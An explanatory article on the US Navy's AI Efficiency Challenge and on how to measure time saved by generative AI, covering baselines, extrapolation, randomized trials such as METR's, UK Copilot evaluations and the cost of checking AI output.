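# The US Navy's AI Efficiency Challenge and the measurement of generative AI productivity

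## What the Navy launched and why

The AI Efficiency Challenge is a contest in which sailors, Marines and civilian employees of the US Department of the Navy report how much working time generative AI saves them. The department includes both the Navy and the Marine Corps. Generative AI here means chatbots such as Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT, which draft text, summarize documents and write computer code. Two of the department's technology officials set up the contest in a memo in March 2026. It drew little outside notice until the end of June, when chief technology officer Justin Fanelli, who had signed the memo, called it "an ROI contest" in an interview. ROI, or return on investment, compares a tool's benefits with its cost.

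Entrants submit figures for the time they saved and a description of the task they did with AI that colleagues elsewhere could follow. GovCIO Media & Research's *Navy Turns AI Adoption into ROI Competition* calls these "verified time-saving data and replicable use cases". The gains then appear on a department-wide scoreboard. The organizers took the format from earlier Marine Corps innovation contests, and the team of the department's chief information officer (CIO) runs the challenge, according to SIGNAL Media's *U.S. Navy*, an article on AI training in the department.

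It isn't clear whether a team can win. GovCIO Media & Research reported that both individuals and teams may enter, but SIGNAL Media quoted a line of the memo promising to "recognize individuals who achieve the greatest measurable time savings". Teams may be able to enter but not win, or the organizers may have widened the rules after March. It's also unclear whether contractors may enter, since they can use the same AI tools as everyone else but neither outlet lists them among the people invited.

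In the memo the two officials gave commands, the Navy's word for its organizational units, four steps for measuring a gain:

1. Time a routine task without AI, to establish a baseline.
2. Time the same task again with AI tools.
3. Check the quality of the output, to make sure that it still does its job.
4. Record the figures in a central Navy portal.

Ordinary staff do the timing as part of their own work. No outside evaluator appears in the published descriptions, so the reliability of any scoreboard figure depends heavily on how carefully someone who wants to be on the scoreboard followed the steps.

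### The March memo

The memo covers the whole department. According to SIGNAL Media, its title begins "Accelerating AI Adoption, Free Training Resources and Measuring Time Savings". Stuart Wagner, the department's chief data and AI officer, signed it with Fanelli. Edwards (2026), in *Justin Fanelli on Navy's AI Efficiency Challenge*, linked to a page for the memo on the department CIO's website, but outsiders know the text only from press accounts, which quote fragments of it.

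The title lists measuring time savings last, and much of the reporting covers the other two subjects. Wagner and Fanelli listed free courses, including a lecture series at the Naval Postgraduate School (the Navy's graduate university in California), outside material from LinkedIn Learning, Google Skills and Microsoft Copilot, and training on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal website for generative AI. According to the memo, as quoted by SIGNAL Media, the courses range from "basic proficiency that all personnel should have" to advanced technical skills.

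In the March memo, the two officials also directed every Navy and Marine Corps organization to move to GenAI.mil. This largely repeated a January 28 order from the department's CIO and its acquisition leaders, which gave all commands until April 30 to move (Edwards, 2026, *Navy Designates GenAI.mil as Enterprise IT Service for CUI, IL5 Generative AI*).

Fanelli gave SIGNAL Media a practical reason for adding a contest to the training notice. People who use the tools will almost certainly save some time, Fanelli said, and they should record it, work out the total over many repetitions, and put the hours to use. Fanelli told GovCIO Media & Research that the department had found "mavericks", people already well ahead of their colleagues in using AI, and wanted to spread their methods and document their successes. Fanelli also hoped that staff would "feel ownership" of the effort and that the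 department could eventually drop whole areas of low-value work. The memo also includes a strategic argument that the speed of adoption now matters more than what the AI can do.

These aims suit a promotional campaign as much as a measurement program. Fanelli said in the same interview that the department wants more people on GenAI.mil, and publicizing successes is a sensible way to attract them. It seems less suited to measuring how much time AI saves the typical clerk or mechanic, because someone who tried it and saved no time has little reason to enter the challenge.

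### DoN GPT and the order to use AI every day

The department had tried its own chatbot a year earlier. MeriTalk reported that it released the tool, DoN GPT, for trial between January and March 2025. DoN GPT ran inside Flank Speed, the Navy's Microsoft cloud service, so it could in principle reach every office user in both services. DefenseScoop's *Inside the Navy's strategic pursuit to prototype and deploy genAI at scale* reported in June 2025 that the developers had finished a 45-day first trial, which they used to find bugs and identify the most promising tasks, and were preparing a second.

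Jacob Glassman, then a senior technical adviser to the Navy's acquisition chief, led the team. For a demonstration, the team had tuned the tool on about 12 years of the Navy's acquisition strategies, the planning documents behind its purchases. Glassman then asked it for a strategy for a joke program, sharks with laser beams on their heads. It produced a draft in five minutes, with some misspellings. Glassman asked why a program office should need three or four full-time staff to write such a document when one person with DoN GPT might manage it in a week. He was guessing at the time saved, and the published account gives no measured baseline. Through the challenge, the Navy now asks people to replace such guesses with figures.

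Glassman also spoke openly about the staff losses behind the tool. By then the Navy had lost about 10% of its civilian staff in the Trump administration's cuts to the federal workforce, with significant losses in contracting, financial management and program offices. He said AI would not replace people but would relieve some of the strain on those who remained. In the published interviews of 2026, Fanelli talks about outcomes, ownership and low-value work but does not mention the staff cuts.

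In December 2025 the Pentagon, the US defense department, which now calls itself the Department of War, took the lead from the Navy. On December 9 it opened the AI platform GenAI.mil to all its personnel, and Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memorandum the same day telling them to use it, according to *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform* (Arroyo, 2025). Some employees wondered whether the invitation that popped up on their screens was a cybersecurity test, according to *Hegseth introduces department to new AI tool* (Lopez, 2025). Posters and an email from Hegseth confirmed that it was real. Hegseth wrote that everyone was to "log in, learn it and incorporate it into your workflows immediately", and that AI should be "in your battle rhythm every single day", a term for a headquarters' regular cycle of meetings, reports and decisions.

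In the passages that Arroyo and Lopez quote, Hegseth asks people to use AI but doesn't mention measuring the results. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 introduced some measurement. In it, Hegseth named seven "pace-setting projects", ranging from tactics for drone swarms to GenAI.mil itself, and called on the department to "measure and manage cycle time and adoption rates", as GovCIO Media & Research reported in *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document*. (GovCIO Media & Research reported that the strategy was signed on January 12. The law firm Holland & Knight, in *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), dated the memoranda to January 9 and Hegseth's speech about them to January 12, which is probably right.) An adoption rate measures how many people use a tool, which can rise even if nobody gets more done. Two months later,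 Wagner and Fanelli went a step further by asking each user for a before-and-after time.

The services issued their own orders between the strategy and the March memo. On January 21, the Marine Corps order *ENTERPRISE GENERATIVE ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE AVAILABILITY AND GOVERNANCE* (2026) made GenAI.mil the service's standard generative AI platform. It also announced the retirement of an older chatbot, NIPRGPT, but let Marines keep using other approved systems for their approved purposes. The department-wide order of January 28 was stricter. Commands had 15 days to report every generative AI tool they ran or planned to run, and within 45 days the owners of those tools would receive notice to start merging them. CDO Magazine's *US Navy Mandates GenAI.mil for Enterprise CUI, IL5 AI Use* (2026) gives the same date and the same April 30 deadline. DoN GPT seems an obvious candidate for merging,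 but neither report mentions it, and its later history is unclear.

### What GenAI.mil offers

GenAI.mil is a website on the Pentagon's unclassified network. Users need a common access card, the military's smart identity card, and a government computer. The AI Rapid Capabilities Cell, a unit in the Pentagon's research office, produced the site, and the Pentagon provides free training for it, according to the Department of War's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025). More than a million people had used it within two months.

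For most users it works much like a commercial chatbot. They can type questions, upload files and return to old conversations. The site also offers retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software looks up relevant passages, for instance in an uploaded manual, and writes its answer from them. It can search the web and has a "deep research" mode for longer inquiries. A sailor might upload a long instruction and ask which parts apply to a given inspection, or paste in rough notes and ask for a memorandum in the right format.

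The site offered few models for most of 2026. It launched with only Gemini for Government, a version of Google's model. OpenAI announced on February 9, in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026), that ChatGPT would join it. ChatGPT Mil, the military version, went live on August 31, and the Pentagon launched xAI's Grok for Government at the same time, as Oliverio (2026) reported in *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform*. Several reports in the spring had wrongly described ChatGPT or Grok as already available. The Air Force's Personnel Center, in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, also described the two as additions to a site that had opened with Gemini.

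ChatGPT arrived more than six months after the announcement, although Hegseth's January strategy had demanded that the newest models reach users within 30 days of public release. The comparison is a little unfair, because developers had to build a version fit for sensitive data. They started in February, and in June an OpenAI official still expected to deploy it in early July, according to Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). The delay matters for the challenge because anyone who timed a task on GenAI.mil between March and the end of August was almost certainly using Gemini, and the same task may take more or less time with another model. An unnamed defense official told Nextgov that Gemini suited searching and ChatGPT suited work with text.

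The new version, ChatGPT Mil, added projects, which keep related chats and files together, and custom GPTs, which are versions of the chatbot that a user sets up for a particular job. The Department of War recommends ChatGPT Mil for document-heavy work in planning, policy, logistics and administration. Fortune (2026) reported that ChatGPT Mil keeps users' data inside its own environment and that OpenAI does not train its models on that data.

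Data rules limit which tasks people can use the site for. GenAI.mil may handle controlled unclassified information (CUI), which Oliverio explains as sensitive government information that isn't classified but still needs specific safeguards. Its security rating is Impact Level 5, a Pentagon cloud standard for some kinds of sensitive unclassified data. The site may not handle classified material or protected health information, such as medical records. The January orders also banned personally identifiable information, which includes names, birth dates and Social Security numbers.

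That last ban has since loosened. Semper Admin Portal's *GenAI.mil Enterprise Platform*, a guide for Marines, reports a newer authorization that the portal received on November 29, 2026. It permits 36 categories of personal data, including names, ranks, military records and financial information. One category is "Medical Information", which seems to conflict with the continuing ban on health records, and the guide tells Marines to keep medical records out. Much of the office work in any squadron or ship's company, such as awards, evaluations, leave and pay, concerns named people. Before the change, anyone who wanted to do that work on GenAI.mil had to remove the personal details first, so the challenge's early entries probably favor tasks that don't concern specific people. Entrants who did remove details would have had to count the time it took to make a fair comparison with the old way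 of working.

In its January order, the Marine Corps warned that generative AI tools may give inaccurate, biased or incomplete information. It made each user responsible for verifying the output before any official use, which also takes time.

### Launched in March, in the news by July

GovCIO Media & Research published its interview with Fanelli on June 30. Edwards summarized it on the trade site Executive Gov the next day, and on July 8 ExecutiveBiz included the challenge in a list of the Navy's uses of AI. Wagner and Fanelli had set up the challenge about three months earlier, though readers that week could easily have thought it was new. All three reports rest on a single interview with Fanelli, who co-wrote the memo. SIGNAL Media spoke to him separately, so its article is the most useful supplement.

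Neither interview gives the date entries opened. Fanelli told GovCIO Media & Research about something that happened in what the outlet called "the first week of the challenge", without saying which week that was. No one has reported a closing date either. Fanelli spoke of rolling challenges, hackathons (short, intensive sessions in which teams build something) and local competitions, which suggests a continuing program with no single final.

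On July 14, the U.S. Navy's *Acting Secretary of the Navy Signs Strategy to Weaponize Data* (2026) announced a new strategy that Acting Secretary Hung Cao had signed. In another interview about the strategy, published by GovCIO Media & Research as *Navy CTO*, Fanelli spoke of "structured challenges" and of measuring results against "the previous baseline", but gave no results from the AI Efficiency Challenge. The strategy also uses a different main measure, "mean time to effect", which is how quickly the Navy turns operational data into results on the battlefield. A yeoman who saves 40 minutes on a weekly report improves the scoreboard, but connecting those minutes to mean time to effect would take a long argument.

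### What is public and what is not

Published sources explain fairly well who runs the challenge, who may enter, what entrants submit and what the four steps are, but they contain very little about outcomes. GovCIO Media & Research named one participant, Senior Chief Aviation Electronics Technician Joyce Silkworth-Mallory, who found several ways to save time in a helicopter squadron during the first week. Fanelli said that "she brought the numbers to prove it", but the article does not give the numbers or describe the tasks. SIGNAL Media described two other people who had built AI tools for their own work, one for ship maintenance and one for purchasing, but did not say that either had entered the challenge.

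As of early December 2026 the department does not appear to have published any of the following:

- the scoring formula, including whether rank depends on total hours or on the percentage of time saved, and whether time spent checking the AI's work counts against the saving
- who verifies an entry, and how
- the number of entries
- the total time saved, or any average
- the overall winners

Some of this may well exist on internal sites, since the portal and scoreboard serve the department's own staff. Submarine Force Atlantic (2026) has named winners of a separate, smaller contest, Project Silent Edge, honoring five sailors on August 26 for AI tools they had built. The evidence that the department-wide AI Efficiency Challenge is working consists of Fanelli's word and unpublished figures from one helicopter squadron.

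## Measuring time saved against a baseline

The first two steps in the March memo produce two times for the same task, the baseline without AI and the time with it. The difference between them is the gross time saved. It is gross because nobody has yet subtracted the minutes spent checking and correcting what the AI wrote. If B is the baseline, A the time with AI and n the number of times a year that someone does the task, the saving is:

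- per task: B − A
- as a share of the old time: (B − A) / B
- per year: n × (B − A)

In an invented example, a petty officer needs 120 minutes to write a report without AI and 45 minutes with it, and the report is due 48 times a year. AI saves 75 minutes per report, or 62.5% of the original time. That adds up to 3,600 minutes, or 60 hours, a year.

But if the report really took 90 minutes before, the saving is 45 minutes each time, or 36 hours a year. The petty officer overstated the baseline by a third, which overstated the saving by two thirds, because the same 30-minute error is a larger share of the saving than of the baseline.

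The percentage error in the time saved is the percentage error in the baseline multiplied by B / (B − A), where B is the true baseline and A is the time with AI. In the example, the multiplier is 90 / 45, so the error doubles. If AI cuts the time for a task by a tenth, the multiplier is ten, and someone who overstates the baseline by 10% will report twice the true saving. If AI cuts the time by nine tenths, the multiplier is only about 1.1.

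### How a baseline goes wrong

The simplest mistake is to recall the baseline from memory instead of timing it. The memo tells commands to measure, but staff who have used GenAI.mil since December 2025 may not have done the job without it recently, and may be tempted to write down what it "used to take". A press release from the software company CORAS relies on an estimated baseline. A Navy program office had estimated that it would need 120 to 160 hours to set up its tracking of the documents a contractor must deliver. It finished in about 30 minutes with the company's AI assistant, and CORAS announced a productivity gain of "240x to 320x". That range comes entirely from the uncertainty in the office's estimate.

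Practice can distort even a properly timed comparison. GovCIO Media & Research reported that staff should time "the same tasks" with AI, which could mean the same document or the next one of its kind. Suppose a chief takes 100 minutes to rank the jobs on a ship's maintenance list by urgency without AI. A second pass through the same list would take 70 minutes even without AI, because the chief now knows what is on it. If the second pass with AI takes 60 minutes, the chief will record a saving of 40 minutes, but 30 of those come from practice. The memo's steps put the unaided attempt first, so practice always favors the AI. Using a fresh list for each timing, and sometimes starting with the AI, would remove most of this bias. Inexperience with the tool has the opposite effect, since a first attempt with a new chatbot tends to be slow.

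Entrants also choose which tasks to time. An engineer at NAVFAC, the command that builds and maintains the Navy's shore facilities, identified drafting work statements for contracts and automating correspondence as ways to save time. A public works office that timed only those two tasks would not learn whether AI saves time on its site inspections. It makes sense to use AI where it works best, but it is a mistake to treat the time saved there as typical of the office's work.

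The effect of novelty is harder to measure. People may try harder in the first weeks with a new tool, or while someone is timing them. *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), from Britain's Department for Business and Trade, tracked 1,000 licenses for Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into programs such as Word and Outlook. Daily use peaked at 50% of license holders on October 8, 2024, a week into the pilot, compared with an average of about 30% on working days. A purchasing clerk who timed card approvals in such a week and projected the savings over a year could overestimate them if use later fell. The clerk might also get better with practice and save more. The only way to find out is to time the task again some months later.

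The last error is counting time saved on tasks that nobody would have done without AI. Suppose a squadron's administrative officer starts using AI to make illustrated slides for a weekly meeting that never had them. The slides take 30 minutes with AI and would take three hours by hand. The entry would show two and a half hours saved, although the squadron now spends half an hour more each week than it did before.

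Staff at the UK Department for Business and Trade kept a diary for a week, noting how long each task took with Copilot and estimating how long it would have taken without it. If someone had done a task only because Copilot was available, or had not used the output, the analysts counted the time spent as a loss. This correction reduced the average saving for editing documents from 1.7 hours to 0.4, and changed the result for generating images from a saving of 1.5 hours to a loss of half an hour.

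METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, found a similar gap when it surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question's wording (METR, 2026). METR had expected the speed figure to be higher than the value figures, partly because people take on extra tasks that AI does quickly but that weren't worth doing before. Its example is an interactive dashboard that a researcher would never have spent days building by hand.

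### Extrapolating from a noticed saving

Fanelli told SIGNAL Media that his advice to people who regularly save time was "let's extrapolate that or scale that to how much time you save". This starts from a saving someone has noticed, so it leaves out the days when the chatbot misreads the source material and the petty officer ends up writing the report by hand. Saving 75 minutes on each of 48 reports would add up to 60 hours. But if the chatbot failed on one report in four and wasted 20 minutes each time, the 36 good reports would save 45 hours and the 12 bad ones would lose four, for a true total of 41 hours.

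A single pair of timings can also mislead, because reports vary. The petty officer might time a hard report by hand at 150 minutes and an easy one with AI at 35. Multiplying the 115-minute difference by 48 reports a year gives a saving of 92 hours. The 48 may also be a guess, since the report might not be due while the ship is in maintenance. Averaging five or six timings by hand and as many with AI, including failures, would be a much safer basis for a yearly figure.

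Governments extrapolate in the same way. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) covered 20,000 British government employees in 12 organizations over three months. Participants reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, which the Government Digital Service extrapolated to 13 days over a full working year. That total is correct for about 225 working days of seven and a half hours, if the savings participants reported near the end of the trial continue for the other nine months.

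A report from the Mack Institute at the Wharton business school extended the method to the US military. It multiplied percentage gains from published studies by 2,080 hours a year per person, or 40 hours a week for 52 weeks with no leave. For about 849,000 people in administrative and knowledge work, it used a gain of 25.1%. In one of the underlying studies, people took longer per case with GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. The report attributed this to short-term inefficiency among new users. That assumption may be right, but the calculation applies it to an entire workforce.

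### What programmers believed and what they did

All these errors would matter less if people could tell, at least roughly, whether AI was making them faster. METR tested this in the first half of 2025 with a randomized trial, described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked for an average of five years on large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to.

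Each programmer listed real jobs that needed doing, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then flipped a simulated coin for each job to decide whether generative AI was allowed. If it was, the programmer could use any AI tools, or none. The programmers reported their working time on each job and usually recorded their screens. They finished 246 jobs, which took two hours on average.

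Beforehand, the programmers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. After the study, they believed that it had cut it by 20%. The jobs actually took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI. Outside experts' forecasts were even less accurate. On average, 34 economists predicted that jobs would take 39% less time, and 54 machine learning specialists predicted 38% less.

The programmers had a decent idea of which jobs would be long. The correlation between their forecasts for individual jobs and the actual times was 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without, where 1 would be perfect. But they were wrong about how AI affected those times. In the recordings, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up when they used AI, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting, reviewing output and sitting idle. Some said the work took less effort with AI, which may have made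 it feel quicker than it was.

The slowdown is almost no help in predicting how fast Gemini drafts a Navy instruction. The programmers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are now several generations old, and they knew their code so well that an assistant had less to add. The 39-point gap between the effect they believed AI had on their speed and the measured effect is more relevant to the challenge, although it comes from only 16 people in one occupation. As of May 2026, METR knew of no other study that had collected both believed and measured effects from the same people.

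METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025. Ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took the returning programmers an estimated 18% less time, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new programmers, the estimate was 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include the possibility that AI had no effect.

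In February, METR (2026) explained why it didn't trust these figures and was changing the design. More programmers than before had refused to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Among those who did join, 30% to 50% said they had held back some jobs because the coin toss might require them to work without AI, and one finished none of the jobs that had to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some people off. Programmers who ran several AI agents at once, or did other work while an agent was running, struggled to say how long any one job had taken.

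The missing people and jobs were probably those where AI helps most, so METR thought its estimates were likely too low. It believed AI was speeding programmers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but couldn't say by how much.

The Navy's contest probably has the opposite bias, since its entrants have an incentive to submit the tasks where AI helps most. But the memo's first step depends on the same unaided work that METR's programmers had come to avoid. As a command adopts GenAI.mil more fully, fewer of its people will still do the task without AI, and it will have to rely more on memory for its baseline. A command that wants good baselines should collect them before it introduces a new tool.

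### What office workers report

Most of the evidence on time saved in office work is self-reported. In the British cross-government trial of Copilot, 7,115 users estimated their savings by choosing from time bands that ran from "none or less than 5 minutes" to more than an hour a day. The Government Digital Service calculated its average of 26 minutes a day by using the middle of each band and counting the top one as 60 minutes. It warned that the figures were self-reported. About 17% of users had noticed no clear saving, while 82% said they wouldn't want to go back to working without Copilot, which gave them a reason to overstate the time it saved.

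A broader survey of workers suggests smaller gains. In *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026), people who had used generative AI in the previous week reported that it had cut their working time by 3.8% on average, or about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week. By comparison, the 26 minutes saved in the British trial are nearly 6% of a seven-and-a-half-hour day. About half of the surveyed users had savings close to zero, and a few said their work now took longer. A small group, from which a contest like the Navy's will draw most of its entries, reported cuts of more than 20%.

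Unusually, the Department for Business and Trade checked the time savings reported in its diaries against timed observations. Its analysts watched six Copilot users and five colleagues without Copilot do short set tasks. The table compares the two methods' estimates of minutes saved per task.

| Task | Diary, as reported | Diary, after removing extra and unused work | Timed sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
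| Summarizing research or reports | 96 | 48 | 29 |
| Data analysis | 120 | 36 | −4 |
| Presentations | 48 | 0 | 8 |
| Writing emails | 12 | 12 | 0 |

The timed tasks had to fit into an hour, so their savings were bound to be smaller than those in the diaries, and whether Copilot saved time matters more than how much. Both methods show a clear gain for summaries, which took Copilot users under 13 minutes in the timed sessions and the others over 41. For data analysis, people reported a raw saving of two hours in the diaries, the second largest for any kind of task, but Copilot users were slower in the timed sessions. Only 11 people took part in all, so one skilled spreadsheet user could have changed that result, and the department treated the sessions only as a supplement to the diaries. Some of the faster work was also worse, a problem that falls under the memo's third step.

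The most recent of these government studies also has the largest comparison group. For *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026), Britain's Department for Work and Pensions surveyed 1,716 Copilot users and 2,535 colleagues without it. About 90% of the users said Copilot saved them time, and 30% put the saving at more than an hour a day. The department then compared the time the two groups reported spending on eight routine tasks, such as writing emails and searching for information. After adjusting for differences between the groups, it estimated that Copilot saved 19 minutes a day.

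That figure appears to be an average across kinds of task rather than a daily total, since the estimates for the eight tasks range from 9 to 26 minutes and average about 19. Added together, they would come to more than two and a half hours a day, which is hard to believe when only 30% of users claimed to save even one hour.

The estimate also depends heavily on whether the researchers adjusted for interest in AI. It was 10 minutes with no adjustment and 11 after adjusting for grade, age, job and health, but 19 once they also adjusted for that interest. They reasoned that people keen on AI may spend longer on these tasks anyway, which would hide part of the saving. But staff had got their licenses by volunteering or being nominated by colleagues, and they answered the question about their earlier interest after months of using Copilot. The department acknowledged both weaknesses, along with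 the lack of measurements from before the trial. A comparison group improves on asking users alone, but it can't fully make up for a missing baseline.

### Letting a coin decide

Random assignment avoids most of these problems, and a command could run a simple version. At the start of a quarter, a ship's office would list the reports, letters and award nominations it expected to write. For each item, someone would estimate how long it should take, write that down, and then flip a coin to decide whether to use GenAI.mil or do it by hand. Staff would time every item and compare the average times for the two groups.

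Because staff list their tasks before the coin flip, nobody can steer the easy items toward AI, and extra tasks that exist only because of AI never get onto the list. Staff do each item once, so practice on the same document can't favor either condition, and nobody has to remember a baseline. Novelty effects would remain, and staff might be tempted to abandon a tedious item when the coin assigns it to be done without AI, so the office would have to record unfinished work.

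Expected times matter because they let researchers correct for differences in difficulty between jobs. In METR's first trial, the jobs randomly assigned to AI happened to be slightly harder. They took 34% longer on average, and the researchers used the programmers' forecasts to correct the estimated slowdown to 19%.

The number of reports a command has to time depends mostly on how small a saving it wants to detect. Suppose that times for the earlier example, the report that takes 120 minutes by hand, typically vary by about 48 minutes either way (the standard deviation). By the usual formula for comparing two averages, an office that wants an 80% chance of detecting a 75-minute saving needs only seven or eight reports written by hand and the same number written with AI. To detect a 12-minute saving, it needs about 250 of each. One petty officer writing 48 reports a year would take more than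 ten years to produce those 500.

In the small trial, writing eight reports by hand gives up ten hours of savings, and record-keeping adds a few minutes per report. In the large one, writing 250 reports by hand gives up 50 hours, and record-keeping for all 500 reports, at five minutes each, takes another 42. Writing all 500 reports with AI would have saved about 100 hours, so a trial that large makes sense only if many other offices will use the result. The Navy wouldn't need to pay its participants. METR's first trial, at $150 an hour for roughly 490 hours of work, must have cost around $74,000 in pay alone.

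Commanders may not want to order people to stop using AI, because Hegseth has told everyone to use it every day. Flipping a coin for each task instead of each person mostly avoids this problem, since everybody still uses AI on about half of their tasks. The office could also roll a die and do only one task in six without AI, which would lose less time but take longer to produce a result. METR has considered shorter, more intensive trials, as well as giving everyone the same set task, which would suit a training day.

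### When rough timing is enough

Most commands arguably don't need any of this. Rough timing takes almost no effort, and if AI saves most of the time on a task, the saving will be clear even against a poor baseline. METR itself still runs surveys, which it calls "flawed but useful", and expects randomized trials to become more expensive as the extra effort of working without AI grows.

The reply is right when the effect is large. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, described having GenAI.mil draft, in five hours, a report to Congress that would otherwise take 200 hours of staff time, according to TechRadar's *Use GenAI.mil, do the best you can*. The 200 is a round number that probably nobody timed. But if the true figure were 100, AI would still have saved 95 hours, and no plausible error in the baseline would make it sensible to go back to the old method. Similarly, the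 petty officer should keep using AI whether the old report took 120 minutes or 90.

Self-reported time savings are unreliable when the effect is small. The programmers METR studied misjudged how much time AI saved them by about 40 percentage points. Nobody knows whether office workers misjudge AI by as much, but if they overestimated by the same amount, a reported saving of 62% would really be about 22%, and a reported saving of 20% would be a loss. Very large claims can also be wrong. METR examined seven survey respondents who said on at least two questions that AI had made their work ten or more times as valuable. It could inspect public results from two of them and concluded that both were overstating the change.

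Ranking people on a scoreboard also requires more precision than deciding whether to use the tool. A saving of 60 hours a year would place the petty officer above a colleague who had carefully timed a saving of 50, while a saving of 36 hours would place the petty officer below that colleague.

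## Checking that the work is still good enough

People can save time on a report by writing a worse one. The third step in the March memo should prevent this, but published accounts describe it only briefly. As GovCIO Media & Research summarized it, commands must "evaluate quality to ensure outputs remain effective". It isn't public who evaluates the output, what they compare it with, or how bad it must be to disqualify an entry.

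"Effective" could refer to at least three standards:

- Acceptable for its purpose: the person who receives the work can do what they needed to do with it.
- As good as before: a reader who compared it with the version written by hand would not think it worse.
- Free of serious error: nothing in it would do real harm if someone relied on it.

Suppose the petty officer's weekly report covers the condition of a ship's pumps, and a chief uses it to decide which pump to repair first. The AI draft is clear and ranks the pumps correctly, so the chief makes the right decision. But it gets one part number wrong, and two weeks later a storekeeper copies that number from the report and orders the wrong seal. The report was acceptable for its purpose, and may have been better written than the old ones, but it contained a serious error.

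Work can also be accurate but worse than before. If AI helps a division write performance evaluations that are correct but all sound alike, a promotion board will find it harder to tell the sailors apart.

The Australian government paid for a report with errors of the first kind. In October 2025 the Associated Press reported that the consulting firm Deloitte would refund part of its fee for a A$440,000 review of automated penalties in the welfare system. The review contained an invented quotation from a court judgment and references to academic papers that don't exist. Deloitte's corrected version disclosed the use of generative AI but left the recommendations unchanged, so a client interested only in the recommendations might have considered the original effective.

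The three standards take very different amounts of work to test. Asking the chief whether the report was useful takes a minute. An office could check whether reports are as good as before by having someone compare a few old and new ones without knowing which are which. Looking for serious errors means comparing the report with its sources line by line. The US Coast Guard, which is part of the Department of Homeland Security, not the Navy, tells its staff to look for made-up facts, misread context, faulty deductions, code that doesn't work and citations that don't exist.

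A clean record is also weaker evidence than it seems. If someone checks ten reports thoroughly and finds no serious errors, the true rate could still be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After a year of 48 clean reports, the upper limit is about 6%, or roughly three bad reports a year.

### Net time saved

Net time saved is the gross saving minus the time people spend checking and correcting the AI's output. With B for the baseline and A for the time with AI, as before, C for the checking time, p for the chance that the work needs redoing and R for the time that takes, the average for each task is:

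net time saved = B − A − C − (p × R)

The petty officer's report took 120 minutes by hand and takes 45 with AI. Suppose checking the draft takes another 20 minutes, and one report in ten still comes back with a problem that takes 150 minutes to fix. Rework then adds an average of 15 minutes per report. The total time is 45 + 20 + 15 = 80 minutes, so AI saves 40 minutes per report rather than 75. Over 48 reports a year, the saving is 32 hours instead of 60.

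The 40-minute saving is an average. Nine times out of ten the petty officer saves 55 minutes, and the tenth time loses 95. Someone who times one report for the challenge will therefore probably record a saving of 55 minutes, even if they include the time spent checking. A bad report may not come back until weeks after they submit the entry.

For a fair comparison, the office should adjust the baseline in the same way, because reports written by hand contain mistakes too. If one in twenty used to come back and also took 150 minutes to fix, the old method took 127.5 minutes per report on average, and the net saving rises to 47.5 minutes. An office that used to proofread its reports should include that time in the baseline.

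Published accounts of the challenge do not show whether entrants must count checking time. Three entrants could therefore claim 75, 55 and 40 minutes for the same piece of work, each believing they had followed the instructions.

The department's own rules on AI are a good reason to count the time spent checking. In a 2023 memo, since superseded, Jane Rathbun, then the department's CIO, called for a thorough human review of AI output, including checks of facts and the credibility of sources, Federal News Network reported. *United States Marine Corps Guidance on Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) went further and told users to "distrust and verify all outputs prior to use". Under the Marine Corps' January 2026 order on GenAI.mil, a Marine who has spent 45 minutes on a draft may not use it officially until he or she has checked it, so the time recorded for the task should include the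 check.

None of these rules specifies how long a check should take. The US Department of Energy's own policy sensibly requires checks "commensurate with the risks and intended use of the output". By that standard, a quick read is enough for a notice about parking, but a letter about someone's pay needs checking against the pay record.

An entrant who counts only their own hours will check too little. In the petty officer's case, skipping the check saves 20 minutes. If an error leads only to 150 minutes of the petty officer's own rework, skipping the check saves time overall unless it raises the chance of rework by more than 13 percentage points, from 10% to over 23%. But if each error also takes up ten hours of other people's time, skipping the check stops saving time once it raises that chance by about 3 points.

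### How well people check

In the timed sessions at Britain's Department for Business and Trade, Copilot users wrote better and more accurate summaries and emails than colleagues without it. Their slides were worse and less accurate, and their data analysis was worse. A command that counted only minutes would still record the slides as a success, because Copilot users made them faster. The sessions were too small to be conclusive about any one task, but quality could plausibly vary this much between tasks, and a command can't assume that an AI good at summaries will also be good at spreadsheets.

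The department also asked users about hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. About 22% said they had noticed some and 43% said they had not. The share who received one is probably higher than 22%, because people can report only the errors they catch. Copilot has changed since that trial in late 2024, so the figure is weak evidence of how often today's models make mistakes.

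People are not especially good at catching AI errors. In a 2026 paper, *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. Participants could consult an AI assistant that the researchers had set up to answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly. In the first experiment, accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than without AI when the assistant was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Paying for correct answers and giving feedback improved performance but did not remove the effect.

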